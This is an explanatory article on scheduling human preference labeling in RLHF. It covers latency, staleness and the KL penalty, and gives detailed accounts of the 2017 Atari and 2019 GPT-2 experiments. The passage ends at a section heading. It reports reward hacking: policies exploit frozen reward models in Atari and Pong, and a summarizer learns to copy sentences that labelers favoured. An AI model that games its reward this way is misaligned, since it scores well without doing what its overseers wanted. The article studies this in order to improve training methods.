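# Online and batched collection of human preferences in RLHF, and the cost of waiting for labelers

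## How human comparisons train a model, and three ways to schedule them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a scoring rule for good work but people can still tell better from worse, as with a helpful answer or a faithful summary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard form of the method to 2017 and divides it into three linked processes. People give feedback on a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate that feedback, and the first model then trains to get high scores from the second.

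Human judgment is the slowest step in this process. A language model can write an answer in seconds, and another model can score it even faster, but a person has to read the alternatives, think and choose. Developers therefore have to decide whether to collect these judgments during training, between training runs, or before training starts.

### From samples to a trained policy

The policy is the model being trained, a rule that produces an output for each input. Labelers are the people who judge its outputs. A labeler typically sees one prompt with two or more outputs and picks the best, and this judgement is called a comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-2. They asked labelers for choices because people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores.

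Reinforcement learning uses far more outputs than anyone could pay people to read. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes, each with a prompt and an output, using at most 60,000 human labels. A reward model scores the outputs in place of people. It takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number r(x, y), and developers train it to give higher numbers to the outputs people prefer.

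The usual recipe rests on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that difference, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons collected:

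−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other))

Here y_preferred is the output the labeler chose, y_other is the one the labeler passed over, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives two summaries of the same article scores of 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first summary 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses the first summary, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chooses the second, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more, to narrow or reverse the gap. A gap of 0 would give a prediction of 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

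Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it so that human-written summaries average 0. The loss also works for choices among more than two outputs. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four outputs at a time, to get more out of each reading of the prompt, and replaced σ with e^r for the chosen output divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two outputs, this fraction equals σ of the difference in scores.

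Once the reward model exists, the policy can train against it. Most projects use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely in small steps. The quantity that PPO maximises is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces output y for prompt x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an output twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the deduction is 0.1 times the logarithm of 20, or about 0.3. The average of the logarithm in the formula over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from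 another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the policy's outputs varied and similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The penalty limits the policy's movement without preventing it. For a given reward function, the policy that maximises R exactly has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues use as a yardstick:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

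The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With β at 0.1, if an output scores half a point above a rival, its probability relative to the rival's is multiplied by e^5, or about 150. If the starting model wrote that output once for every 150 times it wrote the rival, the two would become equally common. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they shift the probabilities in the same direction.

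### Why a reward model goes out of date

Those once-rare answers cause problems because labelers have judged hardly any of them. For example, the starting model might write summaries of 20 to 40 words, and labelers might tend to prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. A reward model could reasonably learn from this that length is good. PPO then makes long summaries more likely, until the policy is writing 90 words, half of them padding. A labeler would object immediately, but the reward model was never trained on a comparison between a padded summary and a tight one, so its score keeps rising.

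This is called distribution shift, meaning that the outputs the reward model now has to score differ from those it learned on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) formalizes the problem by comparing two reward models, one that best fits human choices between the starting policy's outputs and one that best fits choices between the current policy's outputs. On the current policy's outputs, the first can at best match the second, and typically does so only at the first training step. Even an unlimited supply of comparisons from the starting policy would not close the gap. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, so fitting some outputs well means fitting others less well. That seems a safe assumption for human taste in prose.

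Training also makes the reward model's errors matter more than their average size suggests. If the reward model scores some unfamiliar outputs too low and others too high, the policy shifts from the underrated outputs towards the overrated ones. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is inaccurate on outputs unlike its training data, which are the outputs the policy will learn to produce.

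The direct remedy is to have labelers compare the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on their answers. Ackermann and colleagues call this costly and time-consuming, and reweight the old comparisons instead. A comparison's weight is the product of two ratios, one for each output, that divide the output's probability under the current policy by its earlier probability. If both outputs are twenty times as likely as before, the weight is 400. This takes no labeling time, but a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the fit, and reweighting can't supply judgements about kinds of output missing from the data.

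Even fresh comparisons can miss some of the reward model's mistakes. Casper and colleagues point out that a policy stops producing outputs the reward model underrates, so labelers no longer see them and cannot correct the error. Developers also have to decide when to ask for new labels. If they ask after very little training, they waste information in the labels they already have, but if they ask too late, the policy moves into regions where the reward is unreliable.

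### Who waits for whom

In online collection, labelers compare samples from the current policy while it trains, and developers update the reward model during the run. Labelers need a steady supply of new samples. If their answers fall behind, developers must either pause training or continue with a reward model that is increasingly out of date relative to the policy.

In batched collection, labeling and policy training alternate. Developers draw a large set of samples from the current policy and send it to labelers. When the labelers finish, developers retrain the reward model, freeze it, and train the policy against it until the run ends. They then sample again, and each such cycle is called a round. Policy training pauses while the labelers work, and the labelers have nothing new to judge while the policy trains, though either group can work on other projects in the meantime. A slow answer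 delays the next round but doesn't interrupt a run in progress, so developers have time to check the labels and discard bad ones before training the reward model on them.

In offline collection, labelers make all their comparisons before policy training begins, usually between outputs of the starting model. Training waits for labelers only once, and nobody has to coordinate their work with a running job. But the reward model has to score the policy's outputs using only what it learned from those initial comparisons, even as the policy changes.

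These schedules form a continuum. Batched collection with a single round is offline collection. As the rounds get shorter, batched collection becomes more like online collection, until the reward model changes within a run.

### Latency, throughput and staleness

"Slow labeling" can mean high latency or low throughput. Latency is the time from generating a sample to having a usable label for it, and throughput is the number of labels returned per hour. If a comparison takes a labeler five minutes, one labeler returns 12 an hour and sixty return 720, but the latency of each label is still at least five minutes. Adding labelers shortens latency only by reducing the time samples wait for a free labeler.

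In many projects, reading and choosing account for only a small part of the delay. *CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) traces the high and unpredictable latency of crowdsourced labeling to several sources. Its remedies include keeping a pool of workers on call and limiting the delay caused by stragglers, the few workers who hold up a batch. Commercial arrangements add much longer delays. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks.

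A labeling system can have both high latency and high throughput. By Little's law, the average number of items in a stable system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each spends there. At 720 labels an hour and a latency of 20 minutes, an average of 240 comparisons are in progress. A developer who keeps that many requests open gets a label every five seconds, though each label is for a sample that is 20 minutes old.

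A 20-minute wait for labels matters more if the policy changes a lot in the meantime. Staleness is how much the policy has changed since it produced the samples being judged. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studies systems that generate samples and train on them in parallel, measures staleness in policy updates rather than time. When a system trains its eighth version on samples from the fifth and seventh, the delays are 3 and 1. A latency of 20 minutes therefore means 4 updates of staleness if each update takes five minutes, and 120 if each takes ten seconds. If the developers pause training until the labels arrive, the latency adds no staleness, but training sits idle for those 20 minutes.

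The number of updates only approximates how much the policy has changed, since some updates barely alter what it writes. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated scoring and distinguishes the ageing of a sample during generation from its ageing in a pool of finished samples. If samples enter the pool faster than training can use them, producing them faster only makes them wait longer. Something similar can happen to human labels stored until the reward model is next retrained.

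The analogy is limited because human comparisons train the reward model, whereas old samples in the systems that He and Li describe are used directly to update the policy. A person's judgment that one summary is better than another remains evidence of human preference after the policy changes, though it may concern outputs that the policy no longer produces.

### What "online" means

Researchers use "online" for several different arrangements. Ziegler and colleagues reserve "fully online" for training in which labelers always judge outputs from a policy that has already learned from almost all the previous labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's early assistants, Bai, Jones and colleagues apply the word to repeated rounds and note that their usage is unconventional because they train a new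 model each time. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists that project and Meta's Llama 2 under "online iterative RLHF".

Many later papers drop the requirement that people label anything during training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm online if it samples outputs from the current policy and offline if it takes them from a fixed dataset. The reward model in its online case was trained on that same fixed dataset. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) also accepts feedback from a reward model or an automatic checker. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the distinction as a scale, based on how many updates pass before the system copies the newest policy into the program that generates samples. Copying after every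 update is online, and never copying is offline.

"On-policy" is also used inconsistently. *BPO* (2024) uses it only for samples from the current version of the policy being trained, and uses "online" more broadly to include samples from earlier stages of the run. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" for anything from the current family of models. Even "offline" can be misleading, since Stiennon and colleagues use it for alternating between large batches of labeling and retraining, which they elsewhere call the batch setting.

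From here on, "online", "batched" and "offline" refer only to when people make the comparisons and when the reward model learns from them. Anthropic's rounds count as batched. A run counts as offline if all of its reward model's human comparisons were made before the run, even if the model scores samples from the newest policy at every step.

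## Atari and simulated robots in 2017: labels within seconds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the OpenAI and DeepMind system that later RLHF projects descend from. The system collected comparisons online and trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a reward, such as the game score, but the researchers hid it from the policy and blacked out the score on the screen. The policy had to learn the goal from people's comparisons, and the researchers used the true reward only to measure its performance.

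### Three processes at once

The system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn a higher total reward from the reward model. The second took short clips of this behavior and showed them to a labeler in pairs. The labeler picked the better clip, called a tie, or skipped the pair if they couldn't compare the clips. The third kept training the reward model on the answers received so far and sent the updated model back to the first process.

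A clip contains many moments, and the reward model scores each one separately. Christiano and colleagues add up the scores within each clip and apply the Bradley–Terry assumption to the totals:

P(labeler prefers clip A to clip B) = σ(Σ r over A − Σ r over B)

They also assume that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

The reward model kept changing while the policy trained, so the researchers chose policy gradient algorithms, which other teams had already used successfully with changing rewards. For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for trying varied actions so that the policy would keep exploring as the reward changed.

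The processes did have to wait for each other at the start. In *rl-teacher*, an open-source implementation of the system, an example run pauses until a person has labeled the first 175 comparisons, then presents another every few seconds. The paper's robotics runs began similarly, and a quarter of their 700 comparisons came from an untrained policy.

### Why labelers could keep up

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and labelers, who could answer with the arrow keys, took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. At four seconds each, the 700 comparisons for a robotics task would take about 47 minutes. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 take about five hours of labor. Training an Atari policy took about a day, so one person working a quarter of that time could supply all the labels. The labor would have cost about $36 at the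 US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

So few answers were enough because the reward model scored nearly all of the policy's behavior. The 5,500 pairs of Atari clips, at 25 timesteps a clip, cover about 0.5% of a run of 50 million timesteps. The simulators also ran much faster than real time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person taught a simulated robot to do backflips by spending less than an hour on about 900 comparisons, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

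The Atari algorithm updated the policy after every 80 timesteps, or about seven times a second in a run that took a day. It therefore made nearly 30 updates in the four seconds a labeler took to compare a pair of clips. A full run had about 625,000 updates, so when the answer arrived the policy was still almost the same as the one in the clips. The reward model also learned from new labels quickly, because it trained continuously on its stored comparisons and, at the reported speed, completed a full pass in less than a minute.

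Those figures exclude the time that finished clips spent waiting for a labeler, which the paper does not report. Labelers also sometimes had to wait for clips. Their instructions told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out.

### Fewer questions as training goes on

Christiano and colleagues did not spread the comparisons evenly over a run. They began each Atari run with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, and trained the reward model on these before reinforcement learning started, to reduce the risk that the policy would learn something bad and never recover. They then let the rate of new comparisons fall roughly in proportion to

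5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames of training so far. The rate halves by the time T reaches 5 million and falls to a third at 10 million. The researchers call this label annealing. It gives the policy a reasonable reward model early on, while saving some labels for the situations that only a better policy reaches.

The schedule required more labeling early in training than late. If T counts the same timesteps as the run's total of 50 million, and the run takes 24 hours, the required rate falls from about 870 comparisons an hour at the start to about 80 at the end. A labeler who answers every four seconds completes 900 an hour, so one person could barely keep up at first but would need to work only about five minutes per hour by the end.

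The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight after the policy changed. By the end of a 5,500-label run, the first 2,500 labels had dropped out of the training data.

The exact shape of the schedule may not matter much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared falling, constant and rising rates of questions with the same total number of labels, and found no big gain from lowering or raising the rate in most of its environments. The experiment used a simulated labeler that never made mistakes. It also trained the policies to explore before the first question, which may have made an early burst of labels less valuable. All three schedules included questions throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they stop.

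### What happened when the labels stopped

Christiano and colleagues had tested that case. In a condition they called "no online queries", they collected all the comparisons offline at the beginning of training, using clips from a policy that had learned nothing yet. The labels were synthetic, meaning that a program compared the true rewards of the two clips and answered at once. The researchers averaged five runs per condition for the robots, with 700 labels each, and three for Atari, with about 5,500 each.

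The offline reward models performed poorly because distribution shift caused them to capture only part of the true reward. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, offline training sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This probably happened because an untrained player misses the ball constantly and almost never scores, so the early clips contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

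The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be given during reinforcement learning, not just in advance. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) uses the term reward hacking for the same failure, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what people wanted.

The test has two limits as evidence about waiting for labelers. It compared labels throughout the run with no labels after the start, but did not test anything in between, such as a fresh batch every few hours. It also used synthetic labels instead of human ones, so human error cannot explain the gap, but synthetic labels are not always a good substitute. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared them with answers from a human crowd on three simulated movement tasks and found them a good substitute only under some circumstances.

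*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up project, tested frozen reward models under more favorable conditions. The team worked on nine games and first trained the policy to imitate an expert player. They kept the falling schedule, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. By the formula, nearly half of those later labels fall in the first fifth of the run and about 8% in the last fifth. After successful runs, the team froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy should have had an easier task than the original one, because the frozen reward model had learned from comparisons made at every stage of training.

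The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found loopholes in the reward function, and its predicted reward rose as its game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. During online training, when a policy starts exploiting a loophole, the exploit soon appears throughout its clips, and the next labels can correct the reward model. Some online runs still had temporary drops in performance.

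This is stronger evidence for fresh labels than the Pong result, because the frozen reward model had seen skilled play. It suggests a reward model can work well for the policy it trained alongside and still contain errors that a different policy will find. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) reproduced the problem with synthetic labels on a simulated running robot. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the policy trained between requests for labels while holding the number of comparisons fixed. With more training between requests, the original policy did better, but new policies trained on the finished reward model did worse. When the policy trained longest, the clips showed mostly good running, and they suspect the reward model learned too little about the stages between bad and good running. Any team that trains a new policy on an existing reward model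 runs this risk.

Recent work suggests that the 2017 conclusion does not always hold. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that repeated questioning requires a person to stay available throughout a long training process. They have a user drive a car for a few minutes, including some mistakes, in a learned simulator of a racing game, and then collect all the comparisons at once from clips of that driving. Their system uses the reward model to plan its actions, so the labels don't need to be updated for a changing policy. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, achieved state-of-the-art results on five Atari games with comparisons from 15 people. Offline collection seems much more workable when the first clips show varied behavior than when they show only an untrained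 policy's random moves.

### When labelers kept their own hours

The 2017 experiments with real people also showed that the timing of labels could affect a run. Labelers booked slots in a spreadsheet and could start up to 10 minutes early or late for the robtasks with simulated robots, and up to 30 for Atari. Progress on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was irregular, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to one labeler who departed from the usual schedule. They had only one human-labeled run for each task, so they could not average out the effect.

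On Atari, human labels often did about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. The researchers give three possible reasons: human error, disagreement between labelers on the same run, and the uneven rate at which labels arrived. An uneven rate can concentrate labels in narrow parts of the state space, the range of situations a game can produce. If a labeler answers 900 questions in an hour and then leaves for the evening, all 900 can come from the policy as it played during that hour, and the reward model has no labels for what the policy learns overnight. The total number of labels would not reveal this gap. The paper does not measure how much of the 40% came from the uneven rate.

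This design is harder to use alone. *DIY RLHF*, a reimplementation by the consultancy AE Studio, notes that the original system relied on a workforce with a fixed schedule. If a lone user stops labeling while training continues, the reward model or the policy can start to overfit to old data. AE Studio therefore adopted batched collection, which is more convenient for one person. Its program collects a batch of clips, waits until the user has labeled all of them, trains the reward model and then the policy for a fixed time, and starts again.

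Ibarz and colleagues had already moved partway toward batched collection. They divided each run into 500 iterations of 100,000 steps and held the reward model fixed within each iteration. Synthetic labels arrived after every iteration, but human labelers labeled clips only about every six hours, or once every 12 iterations. At that pace a run takes about ten days, though the labeling itself takes about nine hours in total at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 labels an hour. This still counts as online collection because the reward model changed during the run, but the latency was hours rather than the seconds of the 2017 system.

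The longer wait did no obvious harm. Human labels gave results similar to synthetic ones in most games and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the worse results to labeling mistakes and to labelers who rewarded something other than the score, such as hitting the ball in Pong. They do not cite delay, but it could have contributed, since the human runs differed from the synthetic ones in both who labeled and how long the labels took. Still, six hours was only 2.4% of a run, so the policy had limited time to change while people judged its clips.

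### Short clips and random starting weights

Christiano and colleagues could choose the length of the clips that labelers watched. People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, and the time they took to judge longer ones grew in proportion to length. The team aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length. Researchers who collect comparisons of language don't have this choice. A labeler comparing two summaries has to read both to the end and know the article well enough to notice what they leave out or get wrong, which takes far longer than four seconds.

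The 2017 policies also started from random weights, so their first clips showed little worth rewarding, and good behavior appeared only later in training. A language model can already write fluent text before RLHF begins, so its first samples give labelers reasonable options to compare. Developers can then use a KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs similar to those samples, which helps explain why a fixed reward model later worked for summarization. In Atari, the same penalty would have kept the policy close to pressing buttons at random.

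## GPT-2 in 2019: online labeling with a half-hour turnaround

Ziegler and colleagues applied the online approach, previously used for games, to text. The team included Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 Atari system, and it expected fresh labels to be crucial again. But labelers now had to read several passages before choosing, and their answers typically took half an hour to come back. Online collection seemed to help with summarization and made no difference to simpler tasks. The team found the system so hard to run, and the labels so hard to check, that it decided to collect future labels in batches.

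The team trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the policy, separately for each of four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a short excerpt from a book, and labelers picked the happiest continuation for the sentiment task and the most vivid one for the descriptiveness task. The other two were summarization tasks, one using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other using Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The team got good results on the two continuation tasks with 5,000 four-way comparisons, and used up to 60,000 for summarization.

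### Keeping training and labeling in step

An online run needs labels at a pace that suits the training. Ziegler and colleagues set the pace with a formula for the number of labels the system must have before it begins episode n:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/Nπ)²)

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, N is the total for the whole run, and Nπ is the number of episodes, two million. The formula gives N₀ at the start, when n is 0, and N at the end. Halfway through, the last bracket equals 1 − (1/2)², or three quarters, so three quarters of the labels collected after training starts have to arrive in the first half of the run.

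If a run uses 60,000 labels and labelers supply 10,000 of them before training, the system needs 47,500 by the midpoint and only 500 in the final tenth. The request rate starts at one label per 20 episodes, falls to one per 40 by the midpoint, and reaches zero at the end. The Atari schedule also requested labels more often early than late, but its rate never fell to zero.

Labelers first compare samples from the starting model, and the system trains the first reward model on those N₀ answers. PPO then starts, and while it runs, the system draws new samples from the current policy and sends them to labelers in batches. It sends another batch whenever the total number of requests is below l(n) + 1,000, which keeps at least 1,000 questions open at all times. PPO pauses whenever fewer than l(n) answers have arrived.

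The system retrains the reward model 19 times during the run, at evenly spaced values of l(n). Each time, it starts again from the starting language model with a new random final layer and makes one pass through all the labels collected so far. One pass is enough to learn from the labels without overfitting to such a small set. Ziegler and colleagues kept all the old labels, whereas the Atari reward model had trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons.

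Replacing the reward model partway through a run could disturb the policy's training. If the new model's scores were spread twice as widely as the old one's, the KL penalty would have half as much weight relative to the reward. The system therefore rescales every reward model so that its scores on the starting model's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1.

The system sent labelers two outputs from the starting model alongside two from the current policy at a constant rate, so the team could track how often the policy beat the starting model. The team also added these answers to the reward model's training data. To measure how often labelers agreed, the system sent 5% of questions to five different labelers. The published label counts include these repeats, so 60,000 labels correspond to about 50,000 distinct questions.

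### Half an hour per label

*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, gives a typical latency of about 30 minutes for answers from Scale AI, which supplied the labelers.

Reading probably took up only a small part of the half hour. In the summarization tasks, a labeler read up to 500 tokens of source text (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each. That is roughly 600 words, which takes two to three minutes to read. A style question was about 120 words. Most of the half hour must have been spent waiting for a free labeler and passing questions and answers between the two companies.

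By Little's law, 1,000 open questions and a latency of half an hour correspond to 2,000 labels an hour. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* gives a higher figure for OpenAI's requirement, about 5,000 labels an hour with a latency under 30 minutes.

The rule about pausing also limited how stale the labels could get. In the example with 10,000 initial labels, the formula requires another 1,000 labels about every 20,000 episodes at the start of the run, and every 40,000 around the midpoint. If labelers answer questions roughly in order, training pauses before the policy gets further ahead of them than that. So in the first half of the run, at most about 1% to 2% of the training took place between generating a sample and receiving its label. The limit loosens later because the formula requires new labels less often, and the last 1,000 labels cover the final 14% of the run.

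A label had no effect until the next retraining. If the 19 retrainings divided the later labels into 20 equal parts, the first came 2.5% of the way through the run and the last at about 78%, with the gaps widening as questions became less frequent. The policy would then have trained against a fixed reward model for its final 450,000 episodes. On average, a label would have waited longer for the next retraining than its question had waited for an answer, so faster labelers would have done little to make the reward model more current.

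### Online against offline

In the offline runs, N₀ equals N, so every label is for outputs from the starting model. To compare two finished policies, the team had three labelers judge the outputs for each of 1,024 prompts and used the majority choice.

Online collection made no measurable difference to the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies each won half of the sentiment prompts, and the online policy won 52% of the descriptiveness prompts. Additional labels also made little difference, with offline policies trained on 20,000 labels beating those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time on the two tasks.

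The style policies changed considerably during training, so the first labels could have gone out of date. The team adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence from the starting model at about 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. At a divergence of 10, a typical continuation by the trained policy is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as it was under the starting model. Over 24 tokens, that is about 1.5 times per token.

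It seems more likely that the reward was easy to learn. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the result may be related to how little data the style tasks needed, and cite earlier evidence that a language model can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. A reward model that has learned what makes a sentence cheerful can probably recognise cheerful sentences the starting model would rarely have written.

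For summarization, by contrast, the online policy beat the offline one on 64% of TL;DR posts and 65% of CNN/Daily Mail articles, with 60,000 labels each, according to the paper's table of human evaluations. The introduction gives 71% for TL;DR without explaining the difference. The 64% figure is safer because it appears with the other results and a description of how the team obtained them.

With 1,024 articles, the standard error on a figure like 64% is only about 1.5 percentage points. Training adds more uncertainty, because two runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different policies, and repeating runs with human labelers is expensive. On TL;DR, the paper's online policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against the one trained on 30,000, but 79% of the time against the one trained on 15,000. Doubling the number of labels should not make summaries worse,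 so chance differences between runs can apparently produce a 60–40 result, which is only slightly smaller than the gap between online and offline.

The automatic scores are no clearer. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Averaged over three versions of the measure, the online policy scored 28.7 on CNN/Daily Mail and the offline policy 25.6. On TL;DR they scored 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CNN/Daily Mail gap may be largely noise. Their smaller online runs support this, scoring 29.6 with 15,000 labels and 27.0 with 30,000, a difference nearly as large as the gap.

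Still, the online policy won on both datasets by almost the same margin. The team also read the offline policy's TL;DR summaries and found that they were often inaccurate. OpenAI wrote more bluntly in its blog post that the offline approach had performed poorly on summarization. The experiment is moderate evidence that fresh comparisons helped, but it included only one pair of runs for each dataset.

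### Labelers who rewarded copying

The same company supplied the labelers whose answers trained the reward model and those who judged the finished policies. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation perilous. It can show that the policy learned to please the labelers, but not that the labelers were judging what the researchers cared about.

In summarization, labelers preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of TL;DR posts and 84% of CNN/Daily Mail articles. The researchers disagreed, and thought the human-written summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. The policy had mostly learned to copy, copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the policy on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

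The policy was somewhat selective in what it copied, and usually skipped a greeting or filler word at the start of a post. Its TL;DR summaries began with the same three words as the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hey" or "so". The researchers could not attribute this selectivity to the reward model, because the starting model also skipped such openings.

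Copying also kept the summaries truthful. The researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and judged 26 of the online policy's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries accurate. For the starting model, the count was 6 on each dataset. For GPT-2 trained to imitate the human-written summaries, it was 8 on TL;DR and 19 on CNN/Daily Mail, because that model paraphrased badly and often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

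The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The starting model copied occasionally, and the copied summaries tended to be accurate, so labelers chose them. The reward model learned to score copies highly, and PPO training then made copying more common.

Labelers preferred copies even to accurate summaries written by people, so accuracy alone does not explain their choices. OpenAI's explanation is that labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." They could spot a copied sentence at a glance, but had to read the article carefully to check a paraphrase.

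This makes the online policy's win over the offline one harder to interpret. If labelers were rewarding copying, fresh labels may have helped the policy copy more reliably, and similar labelers would then have judged its summaries better. The researchers found that the offline summaries were inaccurate, which suggests a real difference in quality, but copying would produce that difference too.

### Checking the labels at speed

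The team says it failed to catch the copying partly because online collection made quality control harder. Scale AI (2019) was already labeling millions of text and image tasks a day when OpenAI approached it, but it described the latency requirement and the subjective questions as a new challenge. It had to maintain quality without having labelers check each other's work.

Scale relied on hidden test questions instead. A few trusted labelers answered many questions about the starting model's outputs, and Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the freelancers' questions, tracked how well each freelancer did on them, and removed those who did badly. It sent more test questions to freelancers whose ability it was less sure of.

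This method works best if labelers can't tell which questions are tests. At the start of a run they couldn't, because the starting model had generated the outputs in both kinds of question. As the policy changed, the real questions began to look different from the tests. By the end of a summarization run, a labeler might see four copied summaries in one question and four loose paraphrases in the next, and could guess that the paraphrases were the test. Ziegler and colleagues confirm that the two kinds became distinguishable during training, but don't report anyone exploiting this. Even an honest labeler's test results became less informative, because they measured skill at judging outputs that the policy no longer produced.

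Scale also had to see several wrong test answers before it could identify a bad worker. By then it had returned some of that worker's other answers to OpenAI, which had used them to train the reward model. The reward model was rebuilt from scratch at each retraining, so the team could in principle have left those labels out the next time, but the policy would already have trained against the faulty scores. The team often noticed drops in label quality only after a run had finished, and sometimes well after.

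Bad work was harder to recognise because the questions were ambiguous. One summary may omit an important point while another gets a name wrong, and careful people will disagree about which is worse. To measure this disagreement, the researchers took 100 sentiment questions and 100 TL;DR questions that five labelers had answered, had two of the paper's authors answer each one, and calculated how often any two people chose the same one of the four outputs.

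| Who answered | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| An author and a labeler | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two authors | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

The paper's main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers, but in the appendix table, reproduced here, those are the rates at which two labelers agreed with each other. The table is probably right, since it is more detailed and includes error margins.

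If the table is correct, labelers on TL;DR agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the authors. One would expect this if many of them shared a shortcut, such as choosing copies, that the authors did not use. High agreement between labelers would then be a poor sign of quality. The main text's version would instead suggest that labelers and authors judged the summaries similarly.

All 200 questions used outputs of the starting model, so the table does not show whether agreement changed as the policies did. An earlier version of the experiment suggests that labelers' standards can shift during a run. In that version, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing policy's outputs. Ratings were also easier to fake, because if most good answers were a 7 or an 8, a labeler who always gave one of those could pass the tests without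 reading anything.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more labels would solve these problems. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people may disagree about which fault is most serious but still agree that each has found a real one, which would make careless work easier to detect.

The checks also added to the cost. The published label counts leave out answers to test questions and the work of labelers whom Scale removed. In a short run, these extra labels could easily outnumber the ones the experiment needed. They added modestly to the longer runs, and Scale could spread the cost of finding good workers over several tasks.

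### The offline labels were rushed too

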